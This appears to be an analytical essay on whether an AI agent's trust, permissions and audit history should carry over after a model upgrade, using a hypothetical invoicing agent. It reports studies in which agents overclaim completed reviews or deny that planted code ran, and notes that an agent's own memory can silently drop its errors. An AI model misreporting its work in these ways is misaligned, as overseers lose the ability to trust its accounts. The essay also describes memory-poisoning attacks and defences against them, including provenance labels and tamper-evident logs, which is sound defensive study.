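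One benchmark adds new instructions at each turn and checks whether the final answer satisfies all of them. The largest gain in success rate from inheriting another model's turns was 13 percentage points, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The largest loss was almost 8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano. The effect depended on which model took over from which, so a company can't infer the effect of an upgrade from the effect of the reverse switch.

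The other benchmark asks questions about a passage of text and scores the answers out of 100 by how many words they share with the correct ones. In Khraishi and colleagues' full results, the best and worst final models were 6 to 10 points apart when they continued from the same history, while changing the history for a given final model made a difference of only 1 to 5 points. On this benchmark, the model that answered mattered more than the model that had written the earlier turns, though the inherited text still had some effect.

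Coding agents inherit much more. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, switched models partway through 500 software repairs. The new model always received the files as the old one had left them, and in some runs it also received the full record of the old model's reasoning and actions. The table shows the share of repairs that passed, averaged over seven switching points.

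| Switch | Old model alone | New model alone | New model with full record | New model with files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 85.8% | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

With the full record, every new model performed between its own level and its predecessor's, which hurt models stronger than their predecessor and helped weaker ones. *New Model, Old Habits* found a similar shift towards the earlier model's behaviour.

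An owner who upgrades usually moves to a stronger model, as in the first two rows, where the new model did better without its predecessor's record. For the Claude pair, discarding all the work and letting Opus start again would even have cost less and solved more of the problems. Replacing the record with a summary helped only a little. Success rates were between 69.6% and 71.8% for Claude, depending on which model wrote the summary, and 68.8% for GPT with either model's summary.

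A memory file is more like a summary than a full record, but these summaries described an unfinished attempt at the same problem, including its mistakes. Ledger's notes mostly describe finished work and general facts about suppliers, so they probably hinder a new model less. The results do support Zhao and Zhao's rule that the new model should open a fresh session. If Ledger has half-checked an invoice when the upgrade arrives, the company should probably let Quill check it from the beginning.

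### Stated and actual compliance

The company would still need to test Quill even if Quill promised to follow Ledger's rules. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, every agent promised to follow the rules, and the judge rated the strength of the promise at least 4 out of 5 in every run, including those without a persona or memory. Yet the baseline agents later broke the rules in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs.

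Every agent promised to comply, so the gap between promise and behaviour equals the violation rate, and a general promise didn't help predict which model would comply more often. The experiment can't show whether a harder question would work better, such as asking the agent to explain how a particular rule applies to its current case.

Telling an agent that it was still the same didn't help either. The anchoring text said that the agent's infrastructure had been updated but its identity and values were unchanged, and that it should return to its documented principles if it noticed any drift. Compliance changed by +1.5 points for GLM, −1.4 for Gemma and −0.6 for DeepSeek, none of which was significant. A modest benefit remains possible, since GLM's interval reaches +4.3 points and the researchers tried only one wording. The result still calls for caution about tests like Letta's, which score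 how firmly an agent insists that it has survived an upgrade.

An agent's account of itself also depends heavily on the question. Zhao and Zhao gave each of their agents a recorded parent, the identity that came before it. All 48 combinations of identity and model named the parent when asked for it directly, but only one did when asked to describe who it was and where it came from. When the researchers asked for specific fields in a follow-up with eight identities, the number of descriptions that included the agent's name, its parent and the correct form of address for its collaborator rose from none to seven. An auditor who asks Quill "Who are you?" may therefore hear nothing about Ledger, even if the lineage is in Quill's files.

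Benchmarks that give an agent an overall identity score often use another model as the judge, and judges can disagree. When Zhao and Zhao had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 grade the same answers, Claude's average was 12.5 points lower, and the two gave identical grades only 48% of the time. A company that switched judges between tests before and after an upgrade could mistake the change of judge for a change in the agent.

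A high identity score may not mean better work either. *Agent Identity Evals* measures whether an agent can be identified, remembers earlier turns, answers consistently, keeps its goals across sessions and recovers after a disturbance. Perrier and Bennett tried these measures on GPT-4o-mini, without replacing the model. In one experiment, the agent scored perfectly on keeping its identity across sessions with and without a searchable memory, but its plans were worse with the memory.

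Some evidence appears to favour external state much more strongly. *Stable Personas* (2026) reports that the assigned persona explained 92.3% of the variation in how agents described their own traits and 89.5% in how observers rated them. The choice of model explained 0.3% and 2.6%. But these shares depend on what the researchers vary. If they compare mild personas with intense ones, the persona will account for most of the differences. The study also measured traits agents expressed in conversation, not whether they kept to a rule when doing so was inconvenient.

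The results differ for actions. In *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026), researchers varied both the persona and the story that framed a task. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much as the persona did of the variation in how agents gathered information, such as whether they read documents, talked to others or ran tests. An agent's role description may therefore determine how it comes across but not how it works. Even if Quill's emails sounded exactly like Ledger's, a supplier would be wrong to infer that Quill checks invoices the same way.

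### Rare errors and a more decisive experiment

These experiments don't fully support either side of the dispute. Loading the old notes into a new model doesn't reliably preserve conduct, so the company can't transfer Ledger's trust level based on the notes alone. But the inherited text often changes what a model does, so a general benchmark score for the new model doesn't fully predict how Quill will behave. The size of each effect depends on the pair of models and on the task. I suspect the notes matter most where they supply a fact or a preference, such as which supplier sends duplicates, and the model matters most where the work takes skill or resistance to pressure.

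The experiments provide very little evidence about rare and serious failures. An agent that makes a disastrous choice once in 1,000 cases has a 62% chance of making none in 480 runs (0.999⁴⁸⁰ ≈ 0.62). Even for ordinary errors, the company would need about 5,800 invoices for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from Ledger's 0.4% error rate to 0.8%.

None of these studies used a model from the GPT-6 generation as the agent, although Zhao and Zhao used one as a judge. Kang and colleagues tested fairly small models, and note that commercial models with more training in following system prompts may respond differently to external state. The existing results don't show whether a stronger model would follow its notes more faithfully or need them less.

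A better experiment would run the old and new models both with and without Ledger's notes, on invoices that neither model had seen. Suppose, as before, that the old model makes 12 errors per 1,000 invoices without the notes and 4 with them. The table gives three invented results for the new model.

| New model without notes | New model with Ledger's notes | What the company would learn |
|---|---|---|
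| 12 errors | 4 errors | The notes help the new model as much as they helped the old one |
| 12 errors | 11 errors | The new model makes little use of the notes, and Ledger's record depended on the old pairing |
| 4 errors | 4 errors | Quill is as reliable as Ledger, but the notes aren't the reason |

The first and last rows have the same final error rate, so testing Quill alone couldn't distinguish them. The difference would matter if someone later deleted the notes or changed the model again.

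Three additions would fix weaknesses in the earlier studies. Every combination should run at least twice, to measure how much results vary between reloads. One version should have irrelevant notes of the same length, to check whether any extra text changes the results. Another should have notes that the new model wrote from the same past invoices, to show whether it matters which model wrote them. Tallam has planned a larger study with a cleared memory and irrelevant filler, and Zhao and Zhao name before-and-after migration tests as a next step.

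The company could run a small version of the test itself, with some planted frauds to cover failures that rarely occur naturally. It should decide beforehand how large an increase in errors it would accept, because a test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. It also has to run the old model's half of the test while the provider still offers that model.

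## Is the memory file good evidence of what the agent did?

The notes that Quill inherits include Ledger's own account of its work, but that account may leave out some or all of Ledger's 4 errors. Ledger's model wrote the file to help with future invoices. The model could shorten, merge or delete any entry, and nobody required it to record its mistakes. An auditor might well start with the file because it is short, readable and still in use, but an audit history has to come from somewhere else, such as the harness or the payment system, and be stored where the agent can't edit it.

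### What Ledger's notes could leave out

Suppose the payment system's log shows the four errors below. The right-hand column shows what is left of each in the notes on the day of the upgrade.

| What happened | What the notes contain |
|---|---|
| Ledger paid a $1,150 invoice twice | "This supplier sends every invoice twice. Check before paying." |
| Ledger paid $940 on a $490 invoice | "Overpaid by $450, refund received." The supplier had only promised the refund |
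| Ledger sent a payment to a closed bank account | Nothing, because the model cut the entry when the file grew too long |
| Ledger paid for goods that never arrived | Nothing, because Ledger never found out |

A reader of the notes would count one error in 1,000 invoices and believe the money had come back. The first entry is a good note because it gives the next model the lesson it needs, but it leaves out the event that led to the lesson.

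Agents often misreport work they have just done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues asked agents on twelve models to review sets of files, then compared each final report with the record of what the agent had opened (*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, 2026). In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. In 80.4% of those runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. The files fitted in every model's context window, so lack of room doesn't explain the omissions.

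*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes 62 trials in which coding agents ran planted code. The agents mentioned the problem in only 13 of their final reports. In 3 of those, they denied that the code had run, although independent logs had recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs. Both studies checked final reports, not memory files, but a model that wrote its notes from a report with a false denial would copy the mistake into them.

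A version history of the notes helps to some extent. In the hosted system that Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes, every change to a note creates a separate version that nobody can later edit, except to remove sensitive content. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, each version records whether the change created, modified or deleted the note, and which session, user, service account or API key made it. An auditor could see that Ledger had cut the entry about the closed account. However, Anthropic may delete versions after 30 days, apart from recent versions of notes still in use, so an auditor who arrived a year later would need an exported copy. Even a complete version history wouldn't show what Ledger paid, because it covers only what Ledger wrote.

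### How well memory survives a change of model

Notes can also become less useful when a different model reads them. Goyal and Ray tested this in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* They made 48 artificial histories, each with 160 questions about facts, changes, contradictions and links between events. The answers were random codes, so a model couldn't know them from training. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each wrote memories of every history, then answered the questions from their own memories and from each other's.

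The histories were stored in four formats: the full text, passages found by search, notes written by the model, and records with a fixed schema. The designer chooses the fields of the records in advance, and the model only fills in values, such as a project's deadline. No model writes the full text or the searchable passages, so only the notes and the records could differ depending on which model wrote them.

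| Format | Reader | Correct from its own memory | Correct from the other model's memory | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% | +9.9 points |
| Notes | Qwen | 47.2% | 33.9% | −13.3 points |
| Fixed-schema records | Llama | 84.6% | 84.5% | −0.1 points |
| Fixed-schema records | Qwen | 98.8% | 98.8% | 0.0 points |

Goyal and Ray had planned to test whether notes lose more than five points on average across the two directions. They don't, because Llama's gain roughly cancels Qwen's loss. But an owner makes only one of the two moves and would see either the gain or the loss in full.

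The fixed-schema result is less general than it looks, because the designers knew what kinds of event the histories contained, so the fields suited the questions. The readers also looked up records differently from notes. A company could give Ledger fields for each supplier's bank account, payment terms and last verified date, but it would struggle to design a field for every unusual thing a supplier might do.

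### Omitted facts and misread notes

A new model might misread its predecessor's notes because they use shorthand that depends on information outside the note. If Ledger wrote "usual terms, as agreed in March", its old model might have interpreted this as ten days because of another note, while the new one interprets it as thirty. Notes also mix facts with plans and doubts, and a new model may mistake an old reminder for a current instruction.

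Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Rosetta Memory*, tested how much wording affects models' answers. They had a model rewrite a set of facts four ways, then gave the versions to six models, including the one that had rewritten them. On one set of questions that require combining two facts, different versions led to conflicting answers 30% of the time. The filter for acceptable rewrites required only a quarter of the key terms to survive, so a few versions may have lost facts, which could account for some of the conflicts.

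Goyal and Ray found that omission was the bigger problem. To find where errors arose, they gave the reader the exact notes it needed, and then the original event. The reader's score from the notes was 58.4 points short of perfect. About 47 of those points came from facts the writer had left out or damaged, 4 from failing to find the right note, and 8 from errors that remained even when the reader had the original event. In an earlier check, Qwen's notes had kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence and Llama's had kept 64.5%. When one model rewrote the other's notes in its own style, accuracy didn't improve.

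If Quill does worse than expected, the cause may therefore be something the old model failed to write down. The company can't fix that from the notes alone. Goyal and Ray tried to restore 90% of the accuracy a model reached when reading its own notes, and rewriting the existing notes never succeeded. Rebuilding the notes from the full history worked in 34 of 48 cases when Qwen did it, at a median cost of about $0.76. It never worked with Llama, which reached its output limit before finishing. A company should keep the original messages and task records where privacy rules allow, and check that the new model can process them.

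Search can fail separately if the company also replaces the embedding model, because the old and new models turn text into lists of numbers that can't be meaningfully compared. In the study, re-embedding every stored passage with a newer model raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but re-embedding half of them raised it by only 5. The software gave no error, because both models produced lists of the same length.

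These results come from two small models and invented histories, and a stronger model would probably write fuller notes. They still show that a memory file's size is a poor measure of what it contains, since Llama's notes in the earlier check were longer than Qwen's.

### Translating notes for the next model

Yang and colleagues tried to solve the problem by training two small language models as translators. The first rewrites each note before storage, using a short profile of the model that produced it. The second rewrites stored notes to suit the model about to read them. In one example, the first turned a note full of search plans into two plain facts about film directors' birth years. The second presented those facts as a table for one model and as a chain of evidence for another.

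The experiment covered every pairing of seven models as writer and reader, with 34 questions from each of two datasets. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how much the answer's wording overlapped with the correct answer. Models reading raw notes scored 13.7 points higher on the first dataset and 25.9 points higher on the second when the notes were their own. With the translators, that advantage disappeared, and average scores rose from 29.7 to 57.3 on the first dataset and from 38.8 to 75.1 on the second.

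Much of this improvement is unrelated to changing models. If the averages cover all 49 pairings, models that read their own notes also gained about 15 points, so the translators seem to produce better notes in general. In another test, they worked fairly well with models they hadn't been trained on, as they would need to after an upgrade. But the questions had two to four steps, and nobody has shown that the method works on a year of supplier notes.

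Translation also makes the memory a worse record. Yang and colleagues warn that translation may restate an error more authoritatively, and they recommend treating rewritten memory as supporting evidence. A company that translates an agent's memory should keep the original notes alongside the translated ones.

### How false entries outlast the model

Upgrading the model doesn't remove false notes from the agent's memory. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) shows how an honest remark can become a false note. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, took a tentative comment that someone had become an administrator and recorded it as fact every time, while a simpler store that kept the original words never did.

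In one test, the person lost her administrator access after mem0 and LangMem had each saved a note that she had it. Both products corrected the note if the change came up in the same session, but if it happened elsewhere, they kept the old claim with no sign of its age. In that case, an agent deciding on access requests wrongly approved 11 of 16 with mem0 and 12 of 16 with LangMem. Gu calls such memories "stale-but-confident" because a note can become false without any change in its wording, and suggests agents treat each one as a hypothesis to check.

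Kwon gave the same false statement to five models from four families, but didn't replace a model partway through. All five acted on the statement. When it included the word "probably", two stopped approving requests and the other three approved fewer. A new model may therefore respond differently to doubt, but only if the memory software hasn't already deleted it.

Repeated summarising can do further damage. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents improved briefly when they kept summarising their experience, then got worse, sometimes performing worse than the same agents with no memory.

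Other false entries come from people who want the agent to misbehave. An agent may read a misleading document, save part of it as a note, and act on the note weeks later, when the document is gone. Switching to a more careful model makes new notes of this kind less likely, but it doesn't remove the ones the old model already saved.

The best protection is a second source. When Kwon let three models check the note against a directory of current access levels, they made no wrong approvals, without having to pass the decision to a person. Quill could similarly check a supplier's bank details against the company's approved list before paying. The directory in the test was always right, so the result doesn't cover a second source that is also out of date.

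### Labelling where each entry came from

A second source won't exist for everything, so some systems also label each memory with its origin, or provenance. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested such a scheme in a simulated office assistant. It works like this:

1. **Writer and source.** The software labels each new entry, so the model can't choose the label. It trusts whatever comes straight from the user. Once the model has opened an outside document, the software marks all its later notes from that session as untrusted and attaches the document's identifier to them.
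2. **Expiry.** Untrusted entries disappear after 20 sessions.
3. **Merging.** When the software combines entries on one topic, the result takes the lowest trust of its parts, all their sources and the earliest expiry date.
4. **Use.** The model sees the label when it reads the entry. It may still ignore it.
5. **Enforcement.** In the strictest version, the software never merges trusted entries with untrusted ones. If an action depends on an untrusted value, the user sees the value and its source and has to confirm it. A confirmed value then counts as the user's own statement.
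6. **Repair.** If a document turns out to be bad, the software removes every entry that it influenced.

Merging by lowest trust prevents a doubtful claim from gaining authority when it is combined with a trusted one. Suppose the finance manager told Ledger a supplier's account number, and an email later gave a different one. Under step 3 alone, the merged entry would be untrusted. That is safe, but the manager's instruction would also become untrusted and would expire. The strict version avoids this by keeping the two separate.

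Motwani ran six models through 60 sessions, five times each, with 150 planted entries per model. The table shows how many of those entries later caused a wrong action. For separate runs with nothing planted, it also shows how many requests the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | Planted entries that succeeded: no labels / labels only / enforced | Requests completed unaided: no labels / labels only / enforced |
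|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% / 67% / 5% | 100% / 93% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 75% / 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% / 1% / 0% | 95% / 82% / 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% / 15% / 0% | 98% / 90% / 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% / 0% / 0% | 100% / 70% / 86% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% / 1% / 0% | 89% / 75% / 86% |

All six models end at 86% because of how the test was built. It included 15 legitimate facts that arrived in outside documents, such as a supplier's new account, and each required one exchange with the user. Across 105 relevant requests, those 15 exchanges come to about 14%. An agent that relied on fewer outside facts would interrupt people less.

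For most of the models, labels without enforcement required more exchanges with the user, because merging kept turning the user's answers back into untrusted entries. Gemini had 155 exchanges with the user, and 80 of them were about something the user had already told it.

The labels-only figures matter most when a company upgrades its model. A company might find that its current model respects labels and decide not to enforce them. If it then moved from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6.1 Terra, the share of planted entries that succeeded could rise from 1% to nearer 15%. This is an inference, because each model in the study read only memories it had written, but Motwani also warns that an update can change whether a model respects labels. A harness that enforces the labels would still do so after the upgrade.

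Memory entries need source labels before a problem arises. When Motwani withdrew the bad documents at the end of each run, 67% to 93% of the planted entries saved by agents without labels remained, because nothing connected them to a source. None remained when the agents used labels. The study didn't measure how many legitimate notes the repair also removed. The planted texts were simple and the simulated user always answered correctly, so real attacks could succeed more often and real users could find the questions more burdensome.

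A label makes a note easier to judge, but it doesn't prove the note is true. For example, a label would show that "refund received" came from a supplier's email, but someone would still have to check the bank statement to confirm the refund.

### What an outside log has to record

To tell which configuration made a payment, an auditor needs at least the following in each log entry. The example uses Ledger's $3,200 payment on the day of the upgrade.

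| Field | Example | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:32 on the day of the upgrade | To place the payment before or after the change |
| Agent | Number 4127, then named Ledger | To find the entry under either name |
| Model | The exact version the provider reported | To catch a fallback model as well as an upgrade |
| Configuration | A hash of the prompt, tools and settings | To tell two set-ups with the same model apart |
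| Memory | A hash of the notes loaded at the time | To establish what the agent had in front of it |
| Authority | The account, the $5,000 limit and any approval | To check that Ledger was allowed to pay |
| Action and result | $3,200 sent, confirmation pending | To show what happened, from the bank's reply |

A hash can confirm that an old file is the right one but can't recreate it, so the company must also keep the old prompts and notes.

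Existing formats cover much of this list. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has separate fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, so an agent can be renamed without splitting its history. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format that requires the agent's identity, action, outcome and trust level. The format is partly meant to meet the EU AI Act's rule that high-risk systems record events automatically.

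A record of an agent's actions can easily leave out the model. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides each event into eight parts, from the action the model proposed to its effects, including who approved it and which documents the agent had consulted. Its format includes hashes of the agent's program and tools but lists no separate field for the model. If Ledger rents its model, those hashes would be the same before and after the upgrade.

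It also matters who writes the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that NIST's cybersecurity centre wants logs that agents can't tamper with. In a draft hosted by the IETF, the platform that runs the log signs each entry with a key the agent doesn't have. Ledger could write anything in its notes without changing the signed entry.

### How hash-linking exposes a later change

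Keeping the agent away from the log doesn't stop an administrator from editing it. Hash-linking, as in Hood's identifier chain, makes such edits visible, because each entry's hash also covers the previous one:

*h*ᵢ = H(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Suppose entry 500 records the duplicate payment of $1,150. If someone changes the amount to $0, entry 500 no longer matches entry 501. If they then change entry 501 to match, it no longer matches entry 502, and so on to the end of the log.

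Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. A simple chain detected nine of the ten edits but missed the one to the last entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. Sealing the entries in batches of 100, with a combined hash for each batch, detected that edit too.

Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate every hash after the edit. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, points out that this is detectable only if somebody outside holds a copy of the latest hash. That copy also exposes a company that shows each side in a dispute a different version of its history. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the batch hashes on a blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events. For Ledger, emailing the latest hash to the auditor every evening would probably be enough.

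Old entries may contain personal data that the company has to delete. Kodathala encrypts the contents of each entry, so the company can erase them without breaking the chain of hashes.

No chain can reveal a payment that was never logged. If Ledger had a second route to the bank that bypassed the logging software, the history would be incomplete even though the chain was intact. The chain also doesn't correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it. The company should regularly compare the log with the bank's statement, which neither the agent nor its administrators control.

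### What the surviving notes can establish

If the hash of a saved memory file matches the one in the log, the company knows what notes Ledger had available when it made a payment. That can explain an error. Ledger may have paid the closed account because its notes still listed it, in which case the company should correct the notes before Quill makes the same mistake. The notes can also help an investigator decide where to look, especially if each lesson cites the log entry it is based on.

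The notes can't establish that Ledger made only 4 errors, because it may have made others that the notes omit. They also can't show that anyone approved a payment, even if they contain the words "approved by finance". Unless each entry names the model that wrote it, a reader may be unable to separate Quill's experience from Ledger's after a few upgrades.

If the company lost its log and kept only the notes, it would still have good reason to give the notes to Quill, but it would have no basis for quoting an error rate of 0.4%.

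## How much of the old record should count after a change

If the company has a reliable log of Ledger's 1,000 invoices and 4 errors, it can give Quill partial credit for that record by counting each old invoice as a fraction of a new one. The right fraction depends on how differently Quill is likely to perform from Ledger, which the company can roughly estimate with a modest test.

### A reputation formula with a discount

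*The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) turns counts of good and bad results into a forecast. After *r* good results and *s* bad ones, the chance that the next result is good is (*r* + 1) ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2). Seven good results and one bad one give 8 ÷ 10, or 80%. The extra 1 and 2 come from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before there is any evidence.

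Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they want to use an old trial's results in a new one. Their power prior gives the old data a weight between 0 and 1, here called λ. For Ledger and Quill, the combined formula is

estimated error rate = (λ × old errors + new errors + 1) ÷ (λ × old tasks + new tasks + 2).

*Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* describes the weight, λ, as the share of the old patients who in effect join the new trial. At λ = 0.1, Ledger's record counts as 100 invoices with 0.4 errors.

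Suppose Quill has handled 50 invoices. The table shows the estimate if it made no errors, the rate the company can be 95% sure Quill doesn't exceed, and the estimate if it made 2 errors instead.

| λ | Estimate after 0 errors in 50 | 95% upper limit | Estimate after 2 errors in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 ÷ 1,052 = 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.4 ÷ 152 = 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 0 | 1 ÷ 52 = 1.9% | 5.7% | 5.8% |

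After a clean start, the estimates differ by a factor of four, although Quill's own results are the same in every row. The last column shows the danger of a high weight. An agent with a true error rate of 4% makes 2 errors in 50 invoices on average, but at λ = 1 the company would still estimate its rate at 0.7%.

On new evidence alone, Quill needs about 300 error-free invoices to put its error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If Ledger's record is given a weight of λ = 0.5, Quill needs 127, and at λ = 1 it needs none, because Ledger's record already meets the standard. At λ = 0.1 it needs about 270. A weight that small saves little time because it counts part of Ledger's errors as well as its successes.

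Jøsang and Ismail also describe a forgetting factor, which reduces the weight of every earlier result each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.99, Ledger's 1,000 invoices would count as about 100 even before the upgrade, when nothing had changed. A forgetting factor suits an agent whose behaviour drifts gradually, but an upgrade happens on a known date, so a single discount on that date fits better.

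### Setting the weight from tests

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the weight that gives the best predictions on average. For a single error rate, it is

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + 2*ND*),

where *N* is the number of old tasks and *D* measures how far the old error rate *p* is from the new one, *q*:

*D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

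With *p* = 0.4% and *N* = 1,000, the formula gives these weights:

| Quill's true error rate | Best λ | Ledger's record counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.39 | 392 invoices |
| 0.4% | 1 | 1,000 invoices |
| 0.8% | 0.29 | 288 invoices |
| 1.2% | 0.12 | 121 invoices |
| 4% | 0.02 | 18 invoices |

The old record should also count for less if Quill is better than Ledger, because Ledger's errors would make Quill look worse than it is. A longer record doesn't help much once the two agents differ. If Quill's rate is 0.8%, even a million old invoices would count as only about 405. The formula is exact only for large samples, so with 4 old errors these figures are approximate.

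Reznik also shows that discounting the whole record predicts better than keeping only its recent part at full weight. Ledger's last 100 invoices have about a two-in-three chance of containing no errors, so a company that kept only those would probably start Quill with a perfect record.

The formula requires Quill's error rate, which is what the company is trying to find out, but a rough figure is enough. On Reznik's scale of prediction loss, using twice the best weight adds about 0.15. If Quill's true rate is 4%, counting Ledger's record in full adds about 25.

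The company could therefore run Quill on 300 old invoices, giving it the notes as they stood before each invoice arrived. If Quill makes no errors, the beta formula puts its error rate at about 0.33%, which gives λ = 0.88. But a true rate of nearly 1% could also produce a run with no errors, and would give λ = 0.18. The company should use the lower weight to set a payment limit. It should also leave those 300 results out of the count of new tasks, or they would influence the forecast twice.

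The old record's weight needs a fresh test for each pair of models. If the violation rates that Kang and colleagues measured were exact, a record of 480 runs would keep a weight of about 0.08 when the agent moved from Gemma to GLM, but 0.70 when it moved from GLM to DeepSeek. They also rank ways to check an agent. The least strict is the agent's own report, then comes another model's judgement, and the strictest is software that compares the agent's decision with a known answer. An invoice usually has a known answer, so Ledger's owner can use the software check.

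Letting the new results determine λ automatically works badly, as Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) show in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*. If the company starts with no view about λ, the average value of λ is 0.5. Even if Quill's results match Ledger's perfectly over an unlimited number of invoices, the average rises only to 0.6, because one old record and one new record amount to a single comparison between models, however many invoices each contains. A company that has made many upgrades has more comparisons, and it could check whether its past choices of λ led to accurate forecasts. Mittal suggests that callers check independent testers in a similar way, by comparing each tester's predictions with their own results and discounting testers who overpredict.

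### A newer model that is probably better

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, prove that an old system's record can be too optimistic an estimate for its replacement, even when the replacement is certainly no worse. Owners usually upgrade an agent because they expect an improvement, so they may assume the old record is a cautious estimate.

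Suppose, for example, that the company thinks Ledger's error rate was either 0.1% or 10%, with equal probability. If it assumes the same about Quill, 50 clean invoices almost rule out the 10% rate, and the expected rate falls to 0.15%. But suppose the new model reduces the 10% rate to 2% and leaves the 0.1% rate unchanged. Quill is now at least as good as Ledger in both cases, yet its expected error rate after 50 clean invoices is 0.63%, because an agent with a 2% error rate often gets 50 invoices right.

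Littlewood and colleagues instead ask how confident an assessor is that the new system is no worse, then take the worst forecast consistent with that confidence. If the company knows that Ledger's error rate is exactly 0.4% and is 90% sure that Quill's is no higher, the worst-case expected rate before any test is 1 − 0.996 × 0.9, or 10.4%, which allows for a 10% chance that Quill gets every invoice wrong. After 50 clean invoices, that figure falls to about 0.48%, so a short test is very good at ruling out a model that fails constantly. But the company still has to justify its 90% confidence, and a higher version number is weak evidence for it.

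### Rare and severe errors

An average error rate counts a $20 overpayment and a $5,000 transfer to a fraudster as one error each. Suppose Ledger makes 4 errors per 1,000 invoices, each costing $50. Over the same number of invoices, Quill makes one $50 error and sends one $5,000 payment to a fraudster. Quill's error rate is half of Ledger's, but it loses $5,050 compared with Ledger's $200.

Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving valuable transactions more weight, so that a long run of trivial ones can't dominate a score. This helps only if the record contains some failures on large payments.

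Suppose neither Ledger nor Quill has ever paid a fraudster. With 1,000 old invoices at full weight and 50 new ones, the company can be 95% sure only that the rate of such payments is below about 0.3%. If each old invoice counts as a tenth of a new one (λ = 0.1), the bound rises to 2%. Quill would need almost 30,000 new invoices without paying a fraudster to show, on new evidence alone, that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At 20 invoices a day, that would take about six years of work.

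The weight that suits ordinary errors may also be wrong for severe ones. A new model could read totals as well as the old one but accept a forged email more readily. The company should start with a weight near zero for fraud, then test Quill on several kinds of planted fraud. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case chance that software will keep running without a failure, which is closer to what the company needs than an average. Planted cases cover only the frauds that somebody thought of, but a payment limit still protects against the others.

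### Five changes and their consequences

The table applies the same reasoning to four agent changes other than an upgrade, and lists suggested treatments of the trust level, permissions and audit history for each.

| Event | Trust level | Permissions | Audit history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming only | Keep it (λ = 1) | Keep them | Keep one log, with both names and the date |
| New model, old memory | Discount the record, using tests of this pair of models | Reduce them, then restore them in stages | Keep one log and record the new model version |
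| Erased memory, old model | Discount work that relied on the notes | Reduce those that relied on the notes | Keep the log, a copy of the notes and the name of whoever erased them |
| Fork | Use the same forecast for each copy while their configurations and notes match | Give the copy none until the owner grants them | Share the log up to the split, then keep two |
| Sale to a new owner | Keep the error forecast while nothing else changes, but assess the buyer separately | End the seller's grants and have the buyer and clients issue new ones | Keep the seller's name on past work and record the date of sale |

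Most of these entries are inferences. Mittal's rule supports a new test after a model change, and Zhao and Zhao's architecture supports withholding authority from a copy. The trust entries for forks and sales assume that the same software with the same notes performs equally well under different control. That assumption may be wrong if the new owner gives it different work.

Erasing the memory can matter as much as replacing the model. In the earlier example, Ledger's old model would have made 12 errors per 1,000 invoices without its notes, so Reznik's formula gives the old record a weight of only 0.12 after someone deletes the notes.

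A fork creates a risk of double counting. If two copies each show a supplier the same record of 4 errors in 1,000 invoices, the supplier might add them up and see 8 in 2,000. The estimated error rate would barely change, but the evidence would look twice as strong. Jøsang and Ismail warn against counting the same feedback more than once. To avoid doing so, the supplier needs the lineage to see that both records cover the same invoices.

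The main views disagree about which events carry the record over:

| Event | Memory and lineage | Exact configuration | Owner's account | Registered identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming only | Yes | Yes, unless the fingerprint includes the name | Yes | Yes |
| New model, old memory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Erased memory, old model | No, if nobody authorised it | Yes, if the fingerprint excludes the memory | Yes | Yes |
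| Fork | To one authorised successor | To every matching copy | To copies the owner runs | To the original number, with a link from the new one |
| Sale | Yes, with an authorised handover | Yes, until the buyer changes something | No | Yes under ERC-8004, but no under AGTP |

The entries for a fork under the account view and a sale under the lineage view are also inferences. Hu and colleagues doubt that reputation can discipline an agent at all. They would reset it after any change of configuration, so they agree with the configuration view when the model changes.

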